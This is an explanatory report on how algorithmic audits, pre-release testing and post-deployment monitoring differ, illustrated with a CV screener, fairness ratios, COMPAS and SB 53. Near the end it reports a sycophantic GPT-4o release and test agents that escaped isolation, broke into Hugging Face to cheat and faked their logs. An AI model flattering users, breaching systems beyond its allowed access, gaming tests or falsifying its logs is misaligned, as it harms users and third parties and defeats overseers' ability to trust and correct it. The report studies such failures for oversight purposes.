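# Algorithmic auditing compared with testing and monitoring in the governance of learned systems

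## What auditing, testing and monitoring are

An algorithmic audit examines a computer system, or the organisation that runs it, against stated criteria. It ends in a verdict that other people rely on, including customers, regulators and insurers. Governing such systems means finding out whether they do harm and getting someone to act on the answer. Auditing is one of three common ways to do this. The other two are pre-deployment testing, which tries out a system before release, and post-deployment monitoring, which continues to observe it in use. All three are harder to do with learned models than with ordinary software.

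A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, called parameters, that are fitted to data, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The trained model does its job more or less well, but reading its parameters tells an outsider very little about how it will treat a given case, so most examiners try it out instead.

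The examples throughout are a CV screener and a general-purpose assistant. The screener is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and it screens CVs for one job. It is fitted to several years of an employer's old applications and the records of whom recruiters invited to interview. It scores each new CV, and applicants above a cut-off get an invitation. The assistant, which people use through a chat window, takes almost any request. It can search the web, run code or send an email for its user, and its developer updates it often. The screener has one kind of input and two possible outputs, while nobody can write down the full range of the assistant's inputs or outputs.

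### Three instruments, four questions

Auditing, testing and monitoring differ in who the examiner is, which things they compare, when they compare them, and what happens after a bad result.

| Instrument | Comparison | Timing | Examiner | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Evidence about a system or organisation, against criteria set beforehand | At a given date, before or after release | An auditor inside or outside the company | An adverse report, on which others may act |
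| Pre-deployment testing | A candidate version's results in trials, against what release requires | Before release | Usually the developer, sometimes invited outsiders | Delay, changes or no release |
| Post-deployment monitoring | Behaviour in use, against expected or earlier behaviour | Continuously after release | Usually the company that runs the system | An alarm, then a repair or withdrawal |

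ISO/IEC's international vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), describes an audit as gathering information about an object and judging objectively how far it meets specified requirements. A note adds that the requirements come first, because otherwise the auditor would not know what information to gather. For learned models, the requirements are often a list of problematic outcomes, meaning harms or failures fixed in advance that the auditor looks for. For the CV screener, the list might have a single entry, that women receive invitations less often than equally qualified men. The auditor submits CVs, counts the invitations and compares the difference with a limit. Extending the verdict to harms off the list, to CVs that nobody submitted or to next year's version requires further assumptions.

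Auditors differ in how independent they are of the auditee, the company or body whose system they examine. ISO/IEC distinguish a first party (the provider of the object), a second party (someone with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser) and a third party (someone independent of the provider and without a user's interest). A consultant whom the provider hires and controls still counts as a first party. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) include independence in their definition of an audit, but they also describe internal audits, which a company's own staff carry out. They write that outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, partly because companies seldom share the results.

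A bad audit result has no consequences by itself. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) argues that accountability requires a forum, such as a regulator or the public, with the power to ask the responsible party for information, discuss it and impose a sanction. An auditor mainly supplies the first of these powers. According to *Auditing algorithms*, a discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) of four British regulators, the consequences depend on whether the audit report stays with management, goes to a regulator or reaches the public. People the regulators consulted complained that too little sometimes happens after an audit, particularly because those affected have no means of redress.

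ISO/IEC defines testing more simply, as the determination of one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. The definition doesn't require a verdict or a particular date. *Pre-deployment* testing is an instrument of governance when its results can change the release decision; without that link, it may still be good research. The developer of the assistant might give a new version several thousand tasks, including some requests for help with a cyberattack, and hold the version back if it complies with too many of those requests. Outsiders can also take part. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites trials in which the British and American government AI institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

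Monitoring begins once a system is at least partly in operation, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The report contrasts this with evaluation before release, which mostly happens in controlled settings that lack the variety of real use. Drawing on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, it sorts monitoring into six kinds by what the observer watches: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure holds up, how people experience it, whether it resists attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society at large. The employer with the CV screener might track each month what share of men and of women get an invitation, and whether the incoming CVs still resemble those in the training data. Someone has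 to decide beforehand which changes raise an alarm and who must respond, because otherwise a dashboard only keeps records.

Auditing, testing and monitoring can each be done with different levels of access to the system. With black-box access, an examiner can only send inputs and see outputs, like an applicant who sends the CV screener two versions of a CV. White-box access lets the examiner inspect a model's parameters and internal activity. Brundage and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include access to the architecture and the training data. They place "gray-box" access between the two, for instance when an examiner can read the assistant's written-out intermediate reasoning but cannot inspect the parameters behind it. They note that most outside evaluators today work with black-box access.

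### Neighbouring terms

Several other activities involve the same systems and often go by the same names. In red teaming, people act as adversaries and try to provoke a failure by any means they can think of. Finding a single vivid failure counts as a success, even if that failure is rare. An impact assessment is a forecast of whom a system might harm and how, usually made by the organisation that plans to use it. Certification adds a formal attestation to an examination. In DRCF's account, an approved auditor certifies that an organisation uses its system in a way likely to meet a given standard. For ISO/IEC, inspection is an examination that may rest on professional judgement where the requirements are only general. Regulators also use the word for their legal power to demand data and code.

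### From matched pairs to frontier AI

The algorithm audit gets its name more from research on racial discrimination than from accounting. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace it to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers worked together to collect evidence of how often discrimination occurred. No civil rights statute yet protected the victims, so the groups had to rely on persuasion, using the information they collected. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for large audits of the housing market. In such an audit, two testers who are alike in every relevant way except race approach the same landlord, and the researchers record how the landlord treats each of them. A consistent difference across many pairs points to discrimination.

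Real people never match perfectly, though, and testers who expect discrimination may subtly cause it. Researchers therefore turned to correspondence studies, in which they send employers invented CVs of equal merit and vary only a cue such as the applicant's name. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in this way, sending four CVs to each employer, and Black applicants heard back far less often; Vecchione and colleagues put the gap at about 50 per cent. But these studies can miss discrimination later in the hiring process. Of more than 100 hiring audits in one later review, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and the review found substantial further discrimination after the first callback. An audit of CV-screening software will also miss any later discrimination if it covers only the screening stage.

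Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) applied the audit method to software in *Auditing Algorithms*. Their opening case is SABRE, American Airlines' flight reservation system, which listed the airline's own flights above better ones. The airline's president told Congress that this was why it had built the system. In 1984 the US regulator required disclosure of the ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms, and described five audit designs.

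A code audit means reading the program. Sandvig and colleagues expected little from it, because no company's code would contain an explicit instruction to discriminate against users who aren't white, and because harm can arise from the combination of code and data. Even expert programmers had disagreed in public about what the published part of the discussion site Reddit's ranking code does. In a survey of users (a "noninvasive user audit"), researchers ask people what a platform showed them, or collect it with their consent. This doesn't disturb the platform, but the researchers don't control the inputs, so it is hard to tell what caused a difference. A scraping audit sends the platform repeated automatic queries and stores the answers. In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users with chosen traits, as in a correspondence study but with software as the applicant. The *Wall Street Journal*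 did this in 2021 with 100 automated accounts that watched videos on TikTok. A crowdsourced audit replaces the programs with paid or volunteer humans. Sandvig and colleagues thought this design the most promising because researchers who used false automated accounts faced a legal risk under US computer crime law, while people they paid to click probably did not.

The housing audits estimated how common discrimination was across a market, and no individual landlord mattered much to the result. By contrast, an audit of a search engine that handles up to 98 per cent of a country's searches examines a single company. Sandvig and colleagues saw that this made their work more like investigative reporting or a prosecution than a survey, and they expected the companies they audited to fight back.

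In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed that companies audit their own systems. They argued that outside audits tend to come after release, when a system has already hurt people, and that outsiders usually see only outputs. A company's own audit team can see the training data and the intermediate versions of a model. It can also work during development, using the company's declared principles as criteria, and its findings can inform a decision to abandon the product. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors are less independent, and they present internal audits as a complement to outside scrutiny, partly because outside auditors can later examine the documents that internal audits produce.

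The 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues aims to give auditors both access and independence. It concerns frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best in performance, including the most capable assistants. In a frontier AI audit, as they define it, third parties use deep and secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit examines a whole company instead of only a platform's outputs, including its information security, its internal use of unreleased models and how its managers make safety decisions. The focus also shifts from discrimination, the original reason for algorithmic auditing, to misuse by criminals, unintended behaviour, theft of models and effects such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues also grade audits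 by how much confidence they justify. The term "audit" now covers both a researcher testing a system with matched CVs and a team admitted to a developer's offices, though the two activities have little in common.

### An unsettled vocabulary

Vecchione and colleagues observed in 2021 that people apply the word "audit" to almost any empirical study of an algorithm. DRCF deliberately use it as an umbrella term for checks of a company's paperwork ("governance audit"), of inputs and outputs ("empirical audit") and of code and data ("technical audit"). *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) extends it to ordinary users who notice something wrong and investigate it together. Its main example is Twitter's automatic photo cropping, which users found to favour white faces over Black ones, although Twitter said it had tested for bias before launch. Such users set no criteria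 beforehand and don't have to report to anyone, so their work is closer to monitoring, except that nobody is in charge of it.

The line between auditing and monitoring is the least clear. Brundage and colleagues make continuous monitoring a component of auditing, because changes to a system can make a sound audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" for any type of measurement after release, which appears to include every audit of a system in use. They describe the common terminology as nascent. Neither usage is wrong, but comparing auditing, testing and monitoring requires definitions in which none includes another.

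This report names each activity by its purpose. Running 1,000 CVs through the screener is pre-deployment testing if the result can hold up the release, and an audit if the result feeds a verdict against stated criteria for others to rely on. The internal audit of Raji and colleagues can be both. Ongoing observation with rules for alarm and response is monitoring even when an auditor does it, and an audit repeated every year is still an audit. Auditors can also examine the testing and monitoring themselves. Brundage and colleagues would give them access to records including a company's own test results, with the prompts and scoring rules, and the dashboards on which its staff monitor the deployed system. An auditor can check whether the assistant's developer ran its release tests honestly, or whether anyone responded to last month's alarms, without sending the assistant any requests.

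## How an audit against a list works and what it assumes

In an audit against a list, the auditor chooses which outcomes to look for, gives each one a measure and a threshold, draws a sample of cases, computes the measures and reaches a verdict. New York City requires a version of this for software like the CV screener. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates in the city unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is public.

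### The steps, worked on the CV screener

Auditors have mostly looked for a few familiar kinds of harm. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 audits of public-facing algorithms. Twenty-nine were mainly about distortion, such as search results that give a skewed picture of the world, and 21 were mainly about discrimination. The other 12 dealt with exploitation or misjudgement. New York City has already drawn up a list of what auditors of hiring tools must check. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires them to compare applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these.

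The result can depend on how finely the audit divides people into categories. In the department's worked example of a tool that screens CVs, women's selection rate is 98 per cent of men's, and every racial or ethnic group's rate is at least 84 per cent of the highest. A figure below 80 per cent, for Native American women, appears only when the audit combines sex with race or ethnicity.

The rule prescribes the impact ratio, which is a category's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any category. A selection rate is the share of a category's applicants whom the tool moves forward. For tools that produce a score instead of a decision, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample. The CV screener produces both scores and decisions, and the two versions of the ratio can differ. If women cluster just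 above the median but the cut-off is much higher, their impact ratio could be 1 when based on scores and well below 1 when based on selections.

Suppose that the screener has selected 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 800 women. The selection rates are 30 and 22.5 per cent, so the impact ratio is 0.225 divided by 0.30, or 0.75. Other measures can give a different impression of the same data. If an auditor compared the rejection rates instead, which are 70 and 77.5 per cent, the ratio would be 0.90. The demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the two selection rates, is 7.5 percentage points. If the screener selected only 2 per cent of men and 1.5 per cent of women, the gap would shrink to half a point, but the ratio of selection rates would still be 0.75.

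None of these measures accounts for qualifications. The harm on the screener's list was that women get fewer invitations than *equally qualified* men, whereas the impact ratio compares all women with all men. A comment in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the proposed audit equated bias with group differences in scores, and that an auditor must also consider whether the scores are valid measures of suitability for the job. The objection is right that the ratio alone cannot establish bias. A ratio of 0.75 can come from a fair assessment of two differently qualified groups, and a ratio of 1 can hide unfair treatment of a better-qualified group. An auditor can still use the ratio to decide where to investigate.

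A verdict also needs a threshold, and the usual one for hiring comes from federal guidelines of 1978. Under the codified text (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) describes this as a "rule of thumb" for keeping the agencies' attention on serious discrepancies, not a legal definition. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

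Small samples can trigger the four-fifths rule by chance. If 50 men and 40 women all have a one-in-four chance of selection, the women's rate falls below four-fifths of the men's in roughly a quarter of samples. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, found in simulations that the rule often signalled adverse impact when the underlying groups did not differ. Adding tests of statistical significance removed many of these false alarms.

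The federal guidelines may soon be rescinded. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that they are unconstitutional. It reasoned that they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent, which pressures employers to make decisions by race. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for its review. The National Law Review reported that the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. The impact ratio calculation would survive because New York's rule sets it out in full, but the four-fifths threshold appears only in the federal guidelines.

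The auditor must also decide where the system begins and ends. The federal guidelines start with the whole path from application to job, and if the total shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually don't examine the separate stages. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York City's rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the decision process around it. If interviewers later favoured women enough to even out the total, the screener's 0.75 would matter only in an audit of the tool alone.

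In New York, auditors must normally use a sample of historical data, which employers collect while using the tool on real applicants, and may pool data from several employers. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, they may use test data instead, such as invented CVs. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has set no standard for statistical significance and no requirements for test data, according to its answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). It also does not require pooled data to come from employers that hired for the same type of job.

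Auditors may not infer an applicant's sex or race from other information, so the calculation excludes people who didn't state theirs. An auditor may also exclude from the ratios any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, if the published summary includes a reason. In the department's example, Native American women are such a category, with 17 of the 2,571 applicants. The tool selected seven of them, and selecting one more would have raised their impact ratio from 0.79 to 0.90.

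The ratio is exactly 0.75 among the screener's 1,800 applicants, but it becomes an estimate when the auditor treats them as a sample of all the applicants the screener might judge. The standard calculation uses the natural logarithm of the ratio, because its chance errors are closer to symmetrical. Its standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is √(1/180 − 1/800 + 1/300 − 1/1,000), or about 0.081. Adding and subtracting 1.96 times this from the logarithm of 0.75, and converting back, gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.64 to 0.88. Intervals calculated this way contain the true ratio in about 95 of every 100 samples. This interval excludes 1, which is strong evidence that the screener selects women at a lower rate than men. But it includes 0.8, so the true ratio could be on either side of the four-fifths line.

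Whether the screener passes therefore depends on what the auditor presumes. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which one claim stands unless the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. If the auditor presumes compliance with the four-fifths rule, the screener passes, because the data can't rule out a ratio of 0.8 or more. If the auditor presumes a violation, it fails, because the data can't rule out a ratio below 0.8 either.

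Cen and Alur point out that a presumption of compliance gives employers a reason to hand over as little data as possible. With a tenth of the applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would run from 0.45 to 1.24, and the audit would no longer show a clear difference between men and women. They also note that a significance test can reject the presumption but can't confirm it. A demand for a "statistically significant" audit is therefore hard to interpret when the auditor presumes compliance and the tool does comply.

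New York avoids the problem by setting no pass mark. Employers must publish the rates and ratios, but according to the department, the law "does not require any specific actions" on the results. Under Local Law 144, the employer could post the 0.75 on its website and keep using the screener, though other laws against discrimination still apply. Applicants, lawyers and journalists have to judge the numbers for themselves.

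### From a pass to "acceptable in use"

Suppose that the screener had selected 228 of the 800 women instead of 180. The impact ratio would be 0.95, its interval would run from about 0.82 to 1.10, and an auditor could pass the screener on either presumption. People who rely on the verdict usually want to know something broader, namely whether the employer can reasonably go on using it. The audit would have found only that the listed outcome stayed within its limit for the applicants examined. To get from there to "the system is acceptable in use" takes three premises:

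1. **Listing premise.** The outcomes that matter can be named and measured before the audit, and the list contains them.
2. **Sampling premise.** The system's behaviour on the inputs tried tells the auditor about its behaviour on the rest.
3. **Sameness premise.** The system in use is the one that the auditor examined, and it behaves as it did then.

If any of these assumptions is false, the conclusion no longer follows, even if the auditor made no mistakes. The screener might treat men and women alike but reject everyone whose CV shows a year off for illness, which isn't on the list. It might handle the audited CVs well but misread those from a country whose degrees have unfamiliar names. Or the employer might have retrained it on newer data since the audit.

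Audits are better at finding fault with a system than at clearing it, because an adverse verdict requires fewer assumptions. If a system disadvantages women, that is a fault even if the audit's list was incomplete. Likewise, if an AI assistant gives one auditor working code for a cyberattack, that proves it can, even if the auditor's requests were unrepresentative.

Some definitions of auditing contain these premises. Bandy reproduces one by Raji and Buolamwini, who audited facial recognition systems, in which an auditor collects and analyses the outputs of "a fixed algorithm or defined model" within a larger system. Calling the algorithm "fixed" assumes that it does not change. They add that auditors can use a mock user population to uncover problematic patterns. This works only if the mock users are enough like the real ones.

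Cen and Alur make similar assumptions. They define an audit as an evaluation against predetermined criteria, so someone must already have set the criteria. For an audit under Local Law 144, they say, the key thing an auditor needs besides the tool's outputs is the distribution of cases on which to test it. They also write that black-box audit results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. Yet they end their paper with a list of open problems that includes how to guarantee that audit evidence reflects the deployed system. Black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful only if the auditor's queries reach the same model as the employer's, under the same conditions.

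### Four senses of "predictable"

"Predictable" has at least four meanings here, and a system can be predictable in one sense but not in another. Saying that an audited system has to be predictable is therefore too ambiguous to sum up the three premises. A slot machine and a hash function, a standard tool of computer security, show the differences between these meanings.

| Sense | Exact meaning | Slot machine | Hash function |
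|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same input, with the system in the same state, always gives the same output | No | Yes |
| Stable distribution of outcomes | Over many cases of a given kind, each outcome keeps the same long-run frequency | Yes | Yes |
| Inference between cases | Known answers for some inputs improve a forecast for another input, beyond what the overall frequencies tell | No | No |
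| Known kinds of failure | People can list in advance the ways in which the system may go wrong, without knowing when it will | Yes | Yes, in its usual uses |

An audit can work very well on a random machine. For example, a slot machine might have three independent reels of ten symbols each, cost one coin to spin, and pay 900 coins for three sevens and nothing otherwise. Nobody can predict the next spin, even from a record of earlier ones. But three sevens come up once in 1,000 spins on average, so the machine returns 90 per cent of the money. A regulator who suspects the owner of cheating can run it a million times. An unaltered machine will pay out about 1,000 times, and almost always between 900 and 1,100. If the owner has secretly set it to pay once in 1,250 spins, it will pay out about 800 times and the regulator will notice.

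A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, but in a good hash function, changing a single comma gives a completely different one. An auditor who has a million texts and their hashes must still compute the hash of a new text, because they can guess it no better than someone who has none.

A hiring tool could compute the hash of each CV, divide it by ten and invite the applicant if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. It would invite about 30 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, and in any large sample its impact ratio would be close to 1. It would also be useless for hiring, and unfair in a way that the impact ratio doesn't measure, since two applicants with almost identical CVs could get opposite decisions. This violates individual fairness, which Cen and Alur define formally as the requirement that the difference between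 two people's outcomes not exceed a fixed multiple of the difference between the people.

None of the three premises requires determinism. It is convenient because an auditor can replay a disputed case and get the same answer, but an auditor can check the slot machine without it. Determinism also guarantees little, as the hash function example illustrates.

The listing premise holds only if the kinds of failure are known. The conditions for the sampling premise depend on the verdict. For a verdict about rates, such as the impact ratio, a stable distribution of outcomes is enough, provided that the auditor samples the kinds of cases the system will meet. For a verdict about particular cases, or one that something *never* happens, the auditor must also be able to infer from tried cases to untried ones. Cen and Alur's formal examples include both types of requirement. One limits the difference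 between two groups' average outcomes, which an auditor can estimate from a random sample. Another limits the maximum loss, the worst result over a whole set of inputs, so a single untried input can overturn the verdict. A thousand harmless answers are weak evidence about the worst of a million unless there is reason to think the untried cases resemble the tried ones.

The sameness premise requires a distribution that stays stable from the audit into later use. It differs from the sampling premise, as calculating the share of women whom the screener invites shows. An auditor can multiply how common each kind of CV is among women by the chance that the screener invites an applicant with that kind of CV, then add up the results. A sample with the wrong mix of CVs gets the first factor wrong, while refitting the model changes the second. Either can make the audited figure misleading, but a better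 sample fixes only the first problem.

### The screener and the assistant

The CV screener roughly meets the premises. It can go wrong only by inviting or rejecting the wrong people, so whoever writes the list mainly has to decide which groups to compare. Real lists leave some groups out. The federal guidelines don't apply to duties under the laws on age and disability discrimination, and New York's required categories cover only sex, race and ethnicity. But an auditor can add age before the audit and compute the same ratio.

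Sampling is reasonable too, as long as the next applicants resemble the earlier ones. The screener's past CVs came from people who wanted this job, so they are about as good a sample as an auditor could get. The sample is weaker when an employer new to a tool relies on other employers' records, as New York allows, because those records may concern quite different jobs. Inference between cases is also reasonable up to a point, since most classifiers usually give similar CVs similar scores. The screener also stays the same, with fixed parameters, until someone refits it, and the employer can know when that happens. New York lets an audit stand for a year, which seems fair for a model that nobody changes but far too long for one that the employer refits every month.

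All three premises are doubtful for the assistant, though randomness is not the main reason. Such systems usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get different answers, but the auditor can send it a hundred times and count how often each answer appears, much as the regulator did with the slot machine.

The assistant's harms are harder to list because its output can be any text, or an action such as sending an email. Whether an output does harm often depends on who asked and what happens next. The same advice about a dose of medicine may be right for one user and dangerous for another. The auditor can list some harms, including help with cyberattacks, but people will find uses for the assistant that nobody foresaw when the list was written, and some of those uses will cause harms that aren't on it.

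An auditor can sample from the pile of CVs, but there is no agreed population of requests to the assistant to sample from, and a problem may appear only after a long conversation or with a particular tool. Many of the requirements are also about what the assistant must never do, so the auditor has to infer from refusals in the sample that it would also refuse rephrasings nobody has tried. This inference is more reliable than it would be for a hash function, because similar requests to the assistant mostly get similar answers. The auditor would still need to know how often they don't, and for which requests.

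Most obviously, the assistant may not stay the same after the audit. The developer may update it in the following week. Even between updates, the web pages it reads and the programs it calls keep changing, so the same parameters can lead to a different answer or action.

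## Can the problematic outcomes be listed in advance?

An audit's list of problematic outcomes usually comes from past harms, statutes or hazard analysis. New York City's rule for hiring tools combines the first two, since it requires an auditor to compute ratios based on past forms of discrimination. In hazard analysis, a method from safety engineering, a team considers how each part of a design could fail and what would follow. A team analysing the CV screener might notice that its file-reading program drops the second page of some CVs. The method helps less with the model itself, because no single parameter has a specified function that could fail.

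A viewpoint article from the IBM Center for The Business of Government argued in the winter of 2019–20 that machine learning has no complete list of wrong practices. It advised auditors to ask instead whether bias had received sufficient attention at each step of development, and acknowledged that what counts as sufficient depends on the context.

### A list made from past audits

The four categories of harm in Bandy's review came from existing audits. Bandy screened more than 500 papers, read 123 in full and kept the 62 that tested a public-facing algorithm for harmful behaviour. Bandy based the categories on the words those studies used for the problems they found. A second reader then sorted 12 of the studies independently, and the two readers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). After they discussed the differences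 and Bandy revised the scheme, they agreed on every study in another set of 12.

The largest category is distortion, which means presenting media in a way that obscures an underlying reality. Discrimination is the second largest. Seven of the remaining studies deal with misjudgement, which covers plain errors such as an advertising system getting users' ages wrong. Five deal with exploitation, the improper use of personal information or of other people's content.

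These categories reflect what auditors had chosen to study. Twenty-five of the audits examined search engines and 12 examined advertising, while only two concerned language processing. Bandy expected later audits to add new kinds of behaviour, and they have. In October 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released an automated auditing tool called Petri and named seven behaviours that its first trial covered:

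- deception
- sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy
- encouragement of a user's delusions
- cooperation with harmful requests
- self-preservation, such as attempts to avoid being shut down
- power-seeking
- reward hacking, meaning completing a task in letter but not in spirit

Among Anthropic's seven examples, deception and sycophancy overlap with Bandy's category of distortion. Most of the others have no counterpart in Bandy's list, because a search engine or a price-setting algorithm doesn't carry out tasks for people and has little opportunity to seek power. Anthropic's examples don't include discrimination. An auditor who used Bandy's categories to examine the assistant would look for slanted answers and unequal treatment but could miss it helping with a crime. One who used Anthropic's examples could miss it writing weaker job references for women.

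### A listed outcome with a disputed measure

People who agree that an outcome belongs on the list may still disagree about how to measure it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS discriminated against Black defendants because its false positive rates differed by race. A false positive here is someone whom the tool rates as high-risk but who doesn't reoffend. The developer, Northpointe, replied, using the same data, that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

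Both can be right. Suppose that a simpler tool gives each defendant one of two labels, and that 50 per cent of group A but 40 per cent of group B go on to reoffend. These invented figures make the tool perfectly calibrated:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labelled high-risk | 750 | 500 |
| High-risk defendants who reoffend | 450 (60%) | 300 (60%) |
| Labelled low-risk | 250 | 500 |
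| Low-risk defendants who reoffend | 50 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| False positives among those who don't reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 600 (33%) |
| Misses among those who reoffend | 50 of 500 (10%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

A judge can interpret each label the same way for both groups, but a defendant who would not have reoffended is almost twice as likely to be labeled high-risk in group A as in group B.

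No adjustment can remove the conflict while the base rates, the shares of each group who reoffend, remain different. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *f* its false positive rate and *m* its miss rate. The tool correctly labels a share *p*(1 − *m*) of the group as high-risk and wrongly labels a share (1 − *p*)*f*. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a person with the high-risk label will reoffend:

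*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *m*)/*f*

If both groups have the same *f* and *m*, the second factor is the same for both, but the first differs because *p* differs. Unless the tool makes no errors, the label then corresponds to different odds in each group, so the tool isn't calibrated. The same is true of the low-risk label, for which the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) × *m*/(1 − *f*).

More data or a better auditor won't settle such a dispute, because someone has to decide which error matters more. Vadlamani and colleagues describe an auditing tool that confirmed both ProPublica's claim and Northpointe's, each under its own definition of fairness. ProPublica's measure protects defendants who wouldn't reoffend, and Northpointe's protects the judge from a label that means different things for different groups. The base rates are also open to doubt, since records of reoffending usually show arrests, and police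 may arrest one group more readily for the same conduct. Bandy doubts that a better measure is the right response, and argues that algorithms in criminal justice need reform or abolition more than they need audits.

The same conflict can arise with the CV screener. If "reoffend" in the table becomes "qualified" and "high-risk" becomes "invited", invited applicants are equally likely to be qualified in both groups, but 90 per cent of qualified applicants in group A are invited, against 75 per cent in group B. This screener would pass an audit that checks calibration but fail one that compares equally qualified men and women. The auditor can at least state which measure the verdict is based on and publish the others beside it.

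Safety is harder to measure than fairness. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that fairness has some written specifications, such as the four-fifths rule, whereas much work on AI safety assumes that people will know unsafe behaviour when they see it.

### Outcomes missing from the list

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that was noticeably more sycophantic than the previous one. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed the company's checks. OpenAI had run automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, safety tests aimed mainly at malicious users, hands-on trials by its own experts, and a comparison trial with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed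 to like the model. Some experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the basis of the automated tests and the user comparison. It finished the release on a Friday, saw a problem by Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI could have listed sycophancy in advance. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. But none of the tests before release tracked it. An outside auditor who used the Model Spec as the criteria would have listed it. So the case is better evidence that companies don't measure every risk they worry about than that nobody can foresee harm.

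Still, two details make it more troubling for the premise that problematic outcomes can be listed in advance. First, the comparison with users relied partly on their approval, which flattery tends to raise, so the harmful behavior could improve the result of a general check. Second, people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and OpenAI writes that this hadn't been a primary focus. A list that was adequate for the old uses had become inadequate because the uses changed.

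In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its internal tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents got out and tried to get information that would let them cheat on the test. It seems that nobody had told them to do this.

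California already had a law, SB 53, requiring developers of frontier models, such as OpenAI, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as meant to produce more evidence about AI risks for later policy. But the law lists four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The harm required ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

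That left the fourth kind, which requires a model to use deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about evaluations was arguably met, since OpenAI had designed its test to measure skill at cyberattacks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure that the deception condition was met, and thought the increased risk of catastrophe was the hardest condition to satisfy.

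At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, outside investigators working within limits agreed with OpenAI reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That finding bears directly on whether the agents used deception, and SB 53 hadn't required the investigation that produced it. Arnold and Llerena had objected in July that the law makes companies establish complicated facts before they have to report, even though the purpose of a report is to bring out such facts.

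The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Having some threshold is reasonable, because an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook an important one. But that argument gives less support to the threshold in SB 53. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had met the law's reporting duty, as the official read it, would have had to find no violation. OpenAI's leaders have since called for a stronger law.

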